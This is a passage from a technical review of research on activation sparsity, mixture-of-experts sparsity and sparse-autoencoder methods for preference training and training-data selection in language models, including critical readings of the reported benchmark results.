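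The team also says that a model with about 40% sparsity can match a dense model of the same size, although their formula implies that the sparse model would need about 1.4 times as many parameters. The discrepancy is smaller than it looks, because 40% sparsity raises the part of the loss above E by only 3.4%, which would be hard to see on a training curve.

Q-Sparse also works on existing models, with a modest loss of accuracy. After another 40 billion tokens of training, the dense version of Mistral 7B averaged 64.6% on five benchmarks, while versions trained with sparsity averaged 63.7% with 3.8 billion active parameters and 61.7% with 2.9 billion. When the original Mistral was instead fine-tuned on instruction data, the dense version scored 66.8% and a sparse version with 4.3 billion active parameters scored 66.4%.

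The 45.58% optimum can't be compared with the much higher figures that researchers report for ReLU models, because it is an average over the inputs to all weight matrices. When the team converted Mistral with an older ReLU-based method as a baseline, 79% of the inputs to the last feed-forward matrix were zero, but sparsity over the whole model was only 28%, so the model still used most of its parameters.

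### Above 90% with ReLU

Feed-forward neurons can become much sparser than Q-Sparse's optimum if the activation function produces zeros. Luo and colleagues trained pairs of models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters, one using ReLU and the other SiLU. They measured sparsity with CETT-PPL-1%, which skips weak neurons until perplexity rises by 1%. With more training data, the share of active neurons fell in the ReLU models and rose in the SiLU models, levelling off in both. The ReLU models were sparser than the SiLU models at every size, and about as capable. At 1.2 billion parameters, the ReLU model scored 60.0% on commonsense reasoning and 53.2% on reading comprehension, against 59.6% and 54.8% for the SiLU model.

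The team then trained a ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters on nearly 800 billion tokens. They give its sparsity as 93.52%, but this is the limit of a curve they fitted to its training history, which estimates the sparsity it would reach with unlimited data. The model ran 4.1 times as fast with PowerInfer, a program that skips inactive neurons, as with llama.cpp, which doesn't. Some of the speedup may come from other differences between the two programs.

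Luo and colleagues also tested skipping more neurons. Average reading comprehension fell by 0.3 points when they allowed perplexity to rise by 1%, by 2.2 points at 5%, and by 3.6 points at 10%. Commonsense reasoning fell by no more than 0.5 points at any of these settings, so a researcher who tested only commonsense reasoning would have thought the extra sparsity barely affected performance.

Luo and colleagues found that the limit of sparsity hardly depends on model size, whereas Szatkowski and colleagues found that larger models usually tolerate more sparsity. This may be because the studies cover different size ranges, as Luo's largest comparison model is about as big as Szatkowski's smallest Gemma. Another possible reason is that Luo and colleagues trained all their models in the same way. Model shape probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Although the Gemma models become wider relative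 to their depth as they grow, while Luo's have similar proportions, relatively wider models were less sparse in Luo's experiments with small ReLU models.

Developers can convert an existing SiLU model into a sparse one. In *ProSparse*, Song, Han and colleagues (2024) replaced the activation function with ReLU and continued training with an L1 penalty on the neurons' outputs, gradually increasing the penalty's weight over several stages. They then raised the firing threshold slightly above zero. Sparsity reached 89.32% in Llama 2 7B, 88.80% in Llama 2 13B and 87.89% in MiniCPM-1B.

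The ProSparse versions of Llama 2 scored higher on average than the original models across seven groups of benchmarks, with 38.46% against 37.96% for the 7B model and 44.90% against 44.06% for the 13B model. But the ProSparse models received up to 89 billion tokens of extra training, including instruction data, that the original models did not. A fairer test would train the original SiLU models on the same additional data. Some scores also fell. The 13B model improved from 20.2% to 28.4% at writing code, but dropped 2.8 points in commonsense reasoning and 4.6 in reading comprehension. Without the code tests, its average would have fallen slightly.

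Increasing the penalty gradually was important. With a constant penalty and the same amount of training, the 7B model reached about the same sparsity (88.62%) but scored only 36.34%. The amount of data also mattered. ProSparse trailed simpler ReLU conversions after 35 billion tokens and caught up only by 89 billion. This supports Yan and colleagues' explanation of why their Llama model collapsed when they switched it to ReLU during preference training, where they had only thousands of examples. Their fixed L1 penalty may have done little for the same reason.

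When Song and colleagues aligned their sparse MiniCPM model with SFT, they had to use a weaker sparsity penalty than at the end of the conversion to avoid harming performance. Sparsity was higher on instruction data with a regular format than on ordinary text, so a model's measured sparsity can vary with the input.

When these experiments were run, most new models used SiLU or GELU. Since then, ReLU² (which squares the output of ReLU) has appeared in competitive models such as Nvidia's Nemotron family. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that 92.73% of activations in the feed-forward layers of the pretrained Nemotron-H-8B-Base were exactly zero, even though no training objective rewarded sparsity. The figure was at least 91.76% in each of 256 batches of text. In a model with 162 million parameters, sparsity rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%.

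Skipping exact zeros doesn't change a model's output, so exploiting this much sparsity in Nemotron-H doesn't lower its performance. Nemotron-H is stronger evidence than a fitted limit or a converted model that high sparsity is compatible with ordinary pretraining at this scale. But Zhu and colleagues were trying to save memory during training rather than compare activation functions, so their measurement doesn't show whether the same model would have performed better with SiLU. They also didn't measure an aligned version.

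### Sparsity in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models enforce sparsity through their architecture. In each layer, a small network called a router gives every expert a score sᵢ for the current token. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ FFNᵢ(x), where gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

In a mixture-of-experts model, the total parameters include all the experts, while the active parameters are those the model uses for one token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active ones. For each token, it runs 8 of the 128 experts in each layer and leaves the other 94% idle. About 10% of its parameters are active, compared with about 6% of its experts, because some parts of the model, such as attention, process every token.

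Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, looked for the best share of idle experts. They trained many models on the same 125 billion tokens, varying the width, the number of experts per layer (8 to 256) and the number active (2 to 16). More experts always lowered the training loss and also improved results on TriviaQA and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. The team uses both tasks to measure memorisation, though HellaSwag arguably tests common sense more than stored facts.

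Adding experts improved performance on GSM8K and a harder variant only up to a point. Sparser models still did better when few parameters were active, but when many were active, the best models were denser, and adding more experts lowered maths scores even as training loss continued to fall.

The team attributes this partly to data. Going from 8 of 64 experts to 8 of 128 doubles the expert parameters without changing the computation per token, which leaves half as much training text per expert parameter. Reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. Memorisation kept improving with fewer tokens per parameter. On this account, the optimal sparsity depends on the amount of training data, and a developer with more data could use more experts before reasoning suffered. If the ratio holds at that scale, the 2 trillion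 tokens that Meta used for Llama 2 would be enough for 100 billion total parameters.

Nakamura and colleagues trained their models further with GRPO and gave them more computation when answering, but the sparsest models still lagged in maths. This is one of the few results on whether post-training can repair the effects of sparsity, but it covers only maths scores, not whether a model does what people ask. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) had reported that extra experts help memorisation more than reasoning, and that on memory-intensive tasks a mixture-of-experts model does as well as a dense one of the same total size.

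A mixture-of-experts model can leave whole experts idle, and it can also leave neurons idle within the experts it uses. When Szatkowski and colleagues applied their top-p rule inside the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts tolerated about as much sparsity as dense models do, and some tolerated far more. Monet divides the model into many more experts, with a modest loss of accuracy.

### Following instructions

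Benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to how sparsity affects an assistant. Alanova, Kazistova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Motivating Next-Gen Accelerators with Flexible N:M Activation Sparsity* on two aligned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used IFEval, a set of prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

The team set half the inputs to the models' weight matrices to zero, in patterns that future chips could exploit. The 2:4 pattern keeps the 2 largest of every 4 neighbouring activations, and 8:16 keeps the 8 largest of every 16. Both give 50% sparsity, but 8:16 is less restrictive because it allows 12,870 arrangements of 16 activations, while four blocks of 2:4 allow only 1,296. The team applied the patterns to both attention and feed-forward blocks, but left out part of Qwen's attention because zeroing activations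 there did severe damage.

One of their methods subtracts a fixed offset from the activations, sets the smallest to zero, then adds the offset back. With the 8:16 pattern, this method lowered accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks by an average of only 0.6% across four aligned models. But on IFEval, the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction fell from 44.6% to 30.0% for Llama and from 71.4% to 51.9% for Qwen, relative losses of 33% and 27%. Even the best method for each model reached only 31.6% for Llama and 54.3% for Qwen with the 8:16 pattern, and 22.4% and 45.7% with the 2:4 pattern.

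The 0.6% average probably makes question answering look too robust, because some sparse versions of Qwen scored higher than the original, offsetting losses in the other models. For Llama alone, silencing 50% of activations, chosen individually rather than in blocks, lowered accuracy on the same four benchmarks by 4.5%, and silencing 70% lowered it by 25%. The 4.5% loss is consistent with Szatkowski's critical sparsity of 44% for this model when the rule silences inputs to all its feed-forward matrices. The loss on IFEval, about 30%, is much larger.

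Alanova and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because IFEval requires a model to generate a long text, while a multiple-choice question mostly requires it to read the prompt. Each generated token depends on those before it, so small errors can add up. If sparsity gave each token a 0.1% chance of a mistake that breaks an instruction, a 300-token answer would have a 26% chance of containing at least one.

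This is plausible, but it would make all long answers fragile, including those that don't test instruction following. Szatkowski's Qwen3-4B models also wrote out their answers, and they tolerated moderate sparsity on maths. That experiment sparsified only feed-forward activations, so attention may be more sensitive. Running IFEval with sparsity only in the feed-forward blocks, and a maths test with sparsity throughout the model, would help distinguish the two explanations.

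Of the activation sparsity studies in this section, only Alanova's measured instruction following. *ActTail* (2026), a method for silencing activations without retraining, is more typical in reporting perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on six benchmarks. Q-Sparse and ProSparse also relied on standard benchmarks, although both used instruction data in training. None of these studies reports how often people prefer a sparse model's answers to those of the dense original, or how often the sparse model refuses harmful and harmless requests.

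The closest evidence on safety is the MonoLoRA fine-tuning experiment, which didn't isolate the effect of sparse activations. It is worth testing refusals separately because they may depend on activations that are unimportant for ordinary questions. A researcher could run the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B at its critical sparsity of 84% and count its refusals, which would require no training.

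## Can preferences be trained through a small set of sparse features?

Setting many of a model's activations to zero can badly damage its ability to follow instructions. A less disruptive approach is to use a sparse autoencoder to find a few features that matter for preferences, without zeroing any neurons. Researchers have tried constraining such features during preference training, training a small network to steer them, steering them without any training, and building a reward model from them. One method matched the preference loss of full fine-tuning while steering only 58 features on a typical token, but the resulting model no longer wrote coherent answers. The other methods did less harm, but they beat ordinary preference training only slightly or only in some tests. Their clearest advantage is that they need fewer computing resources.

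### Constraining features during training

Token-level DPO (TDPO) is a variant of DPO that adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model at each token. To compute it, developers need the probability of every word in the vocabulary at every position, or about 262 million numbers for a 1,024-token text with Gemma 2. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, replace this penalty with one on SAE features. Their method, Feature-level constrained Preference Optimization (FPO), has the loss

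loss = −ln σ(a − m − δ)

a = (β/|y⁺|) ln π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) ln π(y⁻|x)

m = (β/|y⁺|) ln π₀(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) ln π₀(y⁻|x)

δ = αβ (D(y⁻) − D(y⁺))

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and α sets the strength of the constraint. The first term, a, is how strongly the current model favours the preferred response, averaged over tokens so that length matters less. The second, m, is the same quantity for the reference model. Without δ, the loss would be DPO's with length averaging.

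Sparsity enters only through D, which measures how far the features have moved:

D(y) = (1/k) Σᵢ (cᵢ − cᵢ⁰)²

Here cᵢ is the strength of SAE latent i in the current model, pooled over the tokens of the response, and cᵢ⁰ is its strength in the reference model. The sum covers only the k strongest latents of each model. Suppose k is 2 and the same two latents are strongest in both models, with strengths of 3 and 1 in the reference model and 2 and 1 in the current one. D is then (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Training treats D(y⁺) as a constant, so the constraint directly limits changes to the features only on rejected responses. The SAE is frozen and the loss doesn't reward having fewer active latents, so FPO doesn't directly push a model's features to become sparser.

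Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on conversations, then trained them with each method on the UltraFeedback preference data. GPT-4 Turbo compared the resulting models' answers on two sets of open-ended questions, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The table shows FPO's win rate against each alternative, where 50% is a tie. The length-controlled figures correct for GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long answers.

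| Opponent | 2B, AlpacaEval | 2B, length-controlled | 2B, Arena-Hard | 9B, AlpacaEval | 9B, length-controlled | 9B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 55.1% | 54.7% | 53.2% | 52.4% | 51.2% | 53.4% |
| DPO | 50.8% | 51.7% | 51.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| SimPO | 52.2% | 51.1% | 51.4% | 51.8% | 50.2% | 51.0% |
| TDPO-2 | 54.0% | 50.9% | 50.6% | 49.9% | 50.2% | 49.5% |

The paper's abstract claims an improvement of over 5 points against state-of-the-art baselines. FPO's only lead that large is over the SFT model, which had no preference training. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so the standard error is about 1.8 points if each is an independent win or loss. FPO's leads over DPO are within that error, and its 4-point lead over TDPO-2 shrinks to 0.9 with length control.

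Comparing FPO with SimPO plus an ordinary KL penalty tests the sparse constraint more directly. FPO's AlpacaEval win rate was one point higher than this baseline's (51.8% against 50.8%), but its length-controlled rate was slightly lower (50.2% against 50.6%). FPO's main advantage is its memory use, which was about 17% lower than TDPO-2's and about the same as SimPO's, because developers can compute the reference model's outputs once, before training.

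### Steering a frozen model

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, keep both the language model and the SAE frozen. They train an adapter, a single layer that reads the residual stream at layer 12 and decides how to change each latent. If z is the adapter's raw output for a latent and τ is a learned threshold, the change is

v = sign(z) · max(0, |z| − τ)

and the latent's strength goes from f to max(0, f + v). With τ at 0.1, raw outputs of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.05 give changes of 0.4, −0.4 and 0. The adapter can therefore strengthen a latent, weaken it or leave it alone. Its training loss is SimPO's plus an L1 penalty on the changes. The team calls this Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning, although SimPO, like DPO, uses fixed pairs of responses.

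They used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and compared the adapter with full SimPO training. Lower preference loss is better.

| Model | Version | Preference loss | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Original | 6.99 | 55.8% | 53.5% | 8.5% |
| 2B | Full SimPO | 2.19 | 61.4% | 4.4% | not given |
| 2B | Adapter | 2.58 | 56.1% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
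| 9B | Original | 6.09 | 61.0% | 75.7% | 34.7% |
| 9B | Full SimPO | 2.74 | 59.4% | 77.8% | not given |
| 9B | Adapter | 2.46 | 62.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The 9B adapter had the best preference loss of the three versions, but it solved no maths problems and lost nearly every AlpacaEval comparison. In one sample answer about Broadway actors, an adapted model ran words together without spaces and switched to other scripts. Full SimPO training also ruined the 2B model's maths, so the adapter may not be the only cause there, but the fully trained 9B model kept its maths ability.

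Ferrao and colleagues blame the lack of a KL penalty, which they think lets the adapter push some features to extreme strengths. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by adding a penalty. They present the adapter as a way to study preference training rather than replace it. For the 2B model, an epoch also took less time and memory with the adapter (50 minutes and 52 GB) than with full training (105 minutes and 93 GB).

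Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, steer features without training an adapter. They use one SAE in an early layer to describe the prompt and another in a later layer to change the answer. From N preference pairs, they compute a table that links the two:

Aᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ gᵢ(x) · (ρⱼ(y⁺) − ρⱼ(y⁻))

The gate gᵢ(x) is 1 if latent i fires unusually often in the prompt and 0 otherwise, and ρⱼ(y) is the share of the response's tokens on which latent j fires. If latent j fires on 2% of tokens in preferred responses to medical questions and 6% in rejected ones, each such pair contributes −0.04 to the entries for the medical latents. When the model answers a new prompt, DSPA does the following:

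1. Find the 32 latents that fire most often in the prompt.
2. Add up their rows of A, which gives every output latent a score.
3. Select the 16 output latents with the lowest scores.
4. At each token where a selected latent is active, lower it by 20% of the strongest latent's activation, stopping at zero.

The experiments started from Gemma and Qwen models that had been through SFT. The table compares DSPA with DPO and with steering a fixed set of SAE features on every prompt. The AlpacaEval win rates aren't comparable with those above because the judge was different.

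| Model | Measure | SFT only | Fixed features | DPO | DSPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MT-Bench | 3.91 | 3.49 | 4.36 | 4.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B | AlpacaEval | 17.5% | 9.3% | 15.8% | 19.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MT-Bench | 4.39 | 4.33 | 5.05 | 5.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 21.1% | 13.6% | 17.4% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | MT-Bench | 4.12 | 3.24 | 5.52 | 4.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval | 13.5% | 8.6% | 24.6% | 17.8% |

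Steering the same features on every prompt made every score worse, so choosing features to suit the prompt seems important. DSPA roughly matched DPO on MT-Bench for the Gemma models, but DPO lowered their AlpacaEval scores, which suggests DPO was poorly tuned. Wedgwood and colleagues acknowledge that they did little tuning of DPO. On Qwen, where DPO worked well, it clearly beat DSPA.

None of DSPA's scores on five multiple-choice tests fell by more than 0.7 points, and it had the best MT-Bench maths scores of the methods compared. Building the table for Gemma-2-9B took 46 minutes on one GPU, while a two-stage fine-tuning method called RAHF-SCIT took almost nine hours. The 46 minutes don't include the time spent fine-tuning the SAEs, and DSPA also has to run the later SAE at every token it generates. DSPA needs little preference data, scoring 4.82 on MT-Bench for Gemma-2-9B with 250 pairs,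 compared with 4.10 for DPO.

### A reward model built from SAE directions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, use SAE features to judge responses instead of changing them. They run preferred and rejected responses through a frozen language model and record which latents are active at the last token. They then take the 128 latents that are more often active for preferred responses by the widest margin, and the 128 that most favour rejected ones. The dot product of the model's activations with each latent's decoder direction gives 256 numbers, and a small network turns these into a score s. Its loss is

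loss = max(0, γ − (s⁺ − s⁻))

so training stops adjusting a pair once the preferred response leads by the margin γ.

SparseRM can also filter training data for DPO. A model wrote a good and a bad answer to each question, and SparseRM discarded the pair if it scored the bad answer higher. For Gemma-2-9B, this filter raised the share of held-out safety pairs that the trained model ranked correctly from 78.1% to 79.9%. The best competing reward model, GRAM, reached 79.3%. On adversarial prompts, filtering with SparseRM raised the result from 58.9% to 60.4%, but the best competitor reached 61.2%. SparseRM trains less than 1% as many parameters as conventional reward models, although it still has to run the full language model to score a response. These tests cover only safety and truthfulness, so they don't show whether DPO with this filter harms other abilities.

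The evidence that the choice of features matters is weaker than the overall scores suggest. The table gives the reward model's accuracy with different inputs.

| Input to the reward model | TruthfulQA | Safety | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 93.6% | 94.7% | 90.3% |
| 256 selected directions | 93.6% | 94.4% | 90.2% |
| Random directions | 90.7% | 93.0% | 88.0% |
| Strengths of SAE latents | 91.4% | 92.4% | 88.4% |

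Random directions came within 3 points of the selected ones, and the sparse latents did no better than random directions overall. Information about preferences therefore seems to be spread widely through the activations rather than confined to a few features.

Liu and colleagues argue that selected directions generalise better to text the model writes itself. Models trained on data filtered with SparseRM beat those trained on data filtered with the version that used all activations by only 0.3 to 1.2 points, and the standard error of the safety score is about 1.3 points with 1,000 test pairs. Generated and training responses also looked more alike in the 256 projected values than in the full activations, but projection alone can cause this. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal but have the same dot product with (0.7, 0.7).

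### How many features work best?

Only experiments that vary the number of features, k, can show whether using few of them helps, and Yin and colleagues report none. When they constrained three layers instead of one, the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly fell from 64.1% to 51.4%. Constraining more layers changes the strength and location of the constraint as well as the number of features, so this drop is weak evidence about sparsity.

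Ferrao and colleagues varied the adapter's L1 penalty. A stronger penalty reduced the number of latents steered, and past a certain point it made the preference loss worse. They also tested an adapter that steers a fixed share of the SAE's roughly 65,000 latents, from 0.1% to 12.8%. The loss was lowest, at 2.69, when it steered 1.6%, or about 1,050 latents. An adapter that could steer a different number of latents for each token did better, with a loss of 2.60 and an average of about 360 latents.

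The final adapter steered only 95 latents on average and had a loss of 2.58. It fit preferences slightly better than the adapter with 360 latents but was far worse at maths, scoring 7.1% on GSM8K compared with 44.1%. Sparsity may not be the cause, because the two adapters also used different SAEs and only the final one kept latents from going below zero. Still, changing fewer features doesn't guarantee less damage to other abilities.

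SparseRM's accuracy fell with fewer than 128 latents selected from each side, and selecting more gave no improvement. DSPA worked best on both Gemma models with 16 steered latents, among the values tested. All three methods therefore have an intermediate optimum, but it ranges from 16 to about 1,050 latents, so no number is best in general. These experiments vary how many features a method changes or reads, not how many are active in the model itself, so they don't show whether aligned models work better with sparser features.

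### Style or content?

To see what their adapter had learned, Ferrao and colleagues had a language model sort the SAE's latents by their written descriptions. "Alignment" latents concern honesty, ethics, safety and the like, while "style" latents concern punctuation, formatting and tone. They then blocked the adapter's changes to each group in turn. In the 2B model, blocking changes to alignment latents raised the preference loss from 2.58 to 2.63, while blocking changes to style latents raised it to 5.12. In the 9B model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 2.67 and 3.21, respectively.

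Per latent, style mattered about 37 times as much in the 2B model and 5.5 times as much in the 9B model. The team estimates that these ratios would be at least 21.7 and 3.1 even if every misclassified latent had no effect. This is good evidence that the adapters relied on style, but it doesn't show that they had to. A new 9B adapter trained so that it couldn't change style latents had a loss of 2.62, only slightly worse than before. Its GSM8K score recovered from 0% to 18.6% and its AlpacaEval win rate from 0.2% to 5.6%, both still far below the original model's.

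DSPA also mostly changes the conversational style of a model's responses. Of the 50 latents it most tends to suppress in Gemma-2-9B, 34 concern the flow of conversation, such as filler phrases and polite openings, and only 5 concern a topic. In a random sample of 50 latents, the figures were 15 and 18. Few of the suppressed latents concern formatting, which was prominent in Ferrao's results. The latent descriptions are only approximate. The second most suppressed latent is described as detecting illegal or harmful activities, but before the team fine-tuned the SAE, the latent with the same number was described as detecting hedging and uncertainty.

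FPO can also affect content. When Yin and colleagues constrained only French-related features, the share of French outputs fell from 80% to 3%, while German and Italian were less affected. Constraining features related to harmful content lowered the attack success rate from 30% to 5%, and constraining safety features raised it to 80%. We need the starting model's scores to interpret these changes, because a constraint should only hold features near their starting values. The share of positive answers fell from 65% to 5% under a constraint on positive sentiment, which looks more like suppression unless the starting model was already very negative.

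### Interpretability is a weak guide to steering

One reason to use an SAE is that features people can understand should be easier to control. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* with 90 SAEs, spanning three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active latents per token. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each latent and try to predict which texts would activate it. To measure steering, they strengthened a latent while the model under study answered a question, and a judge rated whether the answer expressed the right concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

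They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of SAEs and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Overall, τ was 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs:

| Active latents per token | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
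| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Only the result for 50 latents is statistically significant. These figures show where interpretability predicts steering, not which sparsity gives the best steering.

Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed how confident the model was about its next token. This roughly doubled average steering scores. Gemma-2-9B's, for example, rose from 0.14 to 0.29 on a scale with a maximum of 2. Interpretability didn't predict which SAEs gained most from this selection (τ = −0.07), and the researchers conclude that it is irrelevant or even harmful for the best steering features. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the gains are percentages. If selection raised one SAE's score from 0.1 to 0.2 and another's from 0.2 to 0.4, their gains would be equal, but the second would still be much better for steering.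 The researchers also steered single concepts, so the study is only indirect evidence about preferences.

### What the SAE leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, which could limit every method that depends on one. Simply replacing activations with reconstructions can be costly, as Park and colleagues found when it lowered Gemma 2 2B's average accuracy by about ten points. But none of these methods does that. FPO uses the SAE only to measure changes during training, and SparseRM takes dot products with the original activations. DSPA adds only the decoded change to the residual stream. Ferrao's adapter adds the reconstruction error back:

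x′ = Dec(f′) + (x − Dec(f))

Here Dec is the SAE's decoder, f and f′ are the latents before and after steering, and the bracket is the part of x that the SAE did not reconstruct. If the adapter changes nothing, x′ equals x exactly.

This keeps the missing information in the model, but the method still can't steer or constrain it. The problem is clearest for FPO. Yin and colleagues prove that keeping the latents close to the reference model's limits the KL divergence, but their proof relies on the SAE reconstructing activations accurately. If the reconstruction error can be as large as ε, two activations with identical latents can be up to 2ε apart, and FPO would not penalise the difference. They also found that, across 32 sets of responses, the feature penalty and KL divergence ranked training methods similarly. This is reassuring about typical behaviour, but it doesn't rule out changes that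 the SAE misses.

Ferrao and colleagues call dependence on SAE quality their main limitation. They suspect that single latents mix preferences with maths ability, and they suggest trying larger dictionaries. Such mixing is a different problem from reconstruction error, since an SAE could reconstruct activations well and still have mixed latents.

Reconstruction error doesn't seem to stop these methods from fitting preferences. The 9B adapter had a lower preference loss than full training, and SparseRM was at most 0.3 points less accurate with 256 directions than with all activations. A better SAE can still help. When Wedgwood and colleagues fine-tuned their SAEs on conversations, DSPA's MT-Bench score for Gemma-2-9B rose from 3.04 to 3.48 (with a stricter judge than in the main results), but for Gemma-2-2B the average over different ways of steering didn't change. Fine-tuning changes both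 an SAE's features and its reconstruction error, so these results don't isolate the effect of the error. A more direct test would train the same adapter on SAEs with similar features but different reconstruction errors, and compare these adapters with one that steers the activations directly.

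## Does training data that covers more features produce a better aligned model?

Developers can also use SAEs to choose training data. They run candidate texts through an existing model and check which SAE features activate. If no text activates a relevant feature, they can add examples that do. Models trained on data that covers more features have scored higher on several tests. But the chosen examples often also differ in length, quality or subject, so it is hard to tell whether coverage alone explains the higher scores.

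### Finding and filling the gaps

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, measure the breadth of a dataset with Feature Activation Coverage (FAC). (This is a different team from the one that measured effective rank in Tülu.) They compare the dataset with an anchor set, a large collection of texts that represents the task. A feature counts as active in a text if its strength exceeds a threshold on at least one token. Then

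FAC = relevant features active in the dataset / relevant features active in the anchor set

If the anchor set activates ten relevant features and the dataset activates six of them, FAC is 60% and four features are missing. The team finds the missing features and writes examples for them as follows:

1. Train an SAE with 65,536 latents on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
2. Show GPT-4o-mini the ten pieces of text that activate each latent most strongly, and have it describe the latent and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
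3. List the relevant latents that fire on the anchor set but not on the seed dataset, which is the data to improve.
4. For each missing latent, have Llama write a few examples from the description. Pick one that activates the latent strongly and one that activates it weakly.
5. Show Llama this pair, have it write more examples, and keep those that activate the latent most.

For instance, one latent fired on questions about robbery and burglary, and Llama wrote a query about what to steal from a rich neighbour's house. The team found 214 missing features for toxicity detection and 2,004 for instruction following. Two people checked a sample of the latents that GPT-4o-mini had labelled relevant, and both agreed with the label in about 85% of cases.

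The reported FAC percentages probably measure the share of missing features that the new data covers, while the formula counts all relevant features. The new toxicity data has a FAC of 81.78%, which is 175 of the 214 missing features, and the reward-modelling figure of 87.82% is 274 of 312. FAC also depends heavily on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 lowers the toxicity figure from 81.8% to 45.8%.

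### Results by task

The team trained classifiers for toxicity detection and reward modelling, and fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3-8B for instruction following. For steering, they used the examples to compute a direction and added it to the model's activations. The table compares their data with the same number of examples from the best of seven other generation methods.

| Task and measure | Baseline | Full human-labelled dataset | Best alternative | FAC-guided data |
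|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection, AUPRC | 39.0% | 49.6% | 58.8% | 62.6% |
| Reward modelling, accuracy | 62.9% | 71.2% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| Steering sycophancy, change in accuracy | 16.7 | 28.0 | 21.3 | 40.7 |
| Steering survival instinct, change in accuracy | −2.0 | 14.0 | 23.3 | 40.0 |
| Instruction following, length-controlled win rate | 1.8% | 7.2% | 11.3% | 20.3% |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is higher when a classifier ranks toxic queries above harmless ones. Random guessing would score about 7%, because about 7% of the test queries are toxic. The steering score is the difference in accuracy between adding the direction and subtracting it.

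FAC-guided data did best in every row, and its win rate on instruction following was nearly twice that of the best alternative. The steering results are much less certain because they are based on only five missing features for sycophancy and seven for survival instinct, and some of the alternatives had standard deviations of around 40 points.

The 23.6-point gain over the toxicity baseline may also overstate the benefit of the training data. Li and colleagues report the same baseline score for training with LoRA and for training only the final classification layer, so part of the gain could come from LoRA. Comparisons between datasets avoid this problem. With LoRA, the lead over the best alternative was 3.8 points, and both scores had standard deviations of about 4. With only the final layer trained, the lead was 3.7 points, and both standard deviations were below 1.

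The method improved reasoning only slightly, raising GSM8K scores by 0.3 to 1.5 points across three models. Of the main tasks, only instruction following tests answers written by a newly trained assistant, and none measures how often such an assistant refuses harmful requests.

### Does coverage predict performance?

Across datasets, FAC had a correlation of 0.95 with toxicity detection (0.93 in a second analysis), 0.85 with reward modelling and 0.72 with instruction following. For steering, the correlation was 0.88 for sycophancy and 0.79 for survival instinct.

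Measures of diversity in the text itself predicted toxicity detection less well. Distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences that are unique, had a correlation of about −0.33. The equivalent measure for parts of speech had a correlation of −0.66, so datasets with more varied grammar tended to do worse. Bigram entropy, which is high when a dataset uses many word pairs evenly, had a correlation of 0.57. Measures of the texts' spread in an embedding space correlated weakly and inconsistently.

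Each point in these comparisons is a whole dataset, so there are probably very few points. If the correlations use the eight synthetic datasets in the main comparison, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.65 to 0.99 for FAC's 0.93 and about −0.2 to 0.9 for bigram entropy's 0.57. FAC is probably the better predictor, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

FAC also has an advantage over the text measures because it counts only features relevant to the task, while they count every kind of variation. This advantage doesn't depend on SAEs. For example, a dataset can have a rich vocabulary and never mention drugs or burglary. It would be fairer to compare FAC with a measure that uses a language model to list the kinds of harm in the anchor texts and count how many appear in each dataset.

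Two experiments test the effect of coverage more directly. In the first, Li and colleagues wrote examples for 30%, 60%, 90% or all of the missing toxicity features. Performance rose with coverage even when they fixed the total at 200 examples, so the gain didn't come only from having more data. This is good evidence that covering more relevant features helps a toxicity classifier.

In the second, they wrote examples for randomly chosen SAE features, which gave an AUPRC of 50.6%, compared with 62.6% for relevant features missing from the seed data. But random features may have nothing to do with toxicity; one latent fires on the word "According". The 12-point difference therefore combines the benefit of relevant examples with the benefit of filling gaps. Writing new examples for relevant features that the seed data already covered would separate the two.

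### Selecting from existing data

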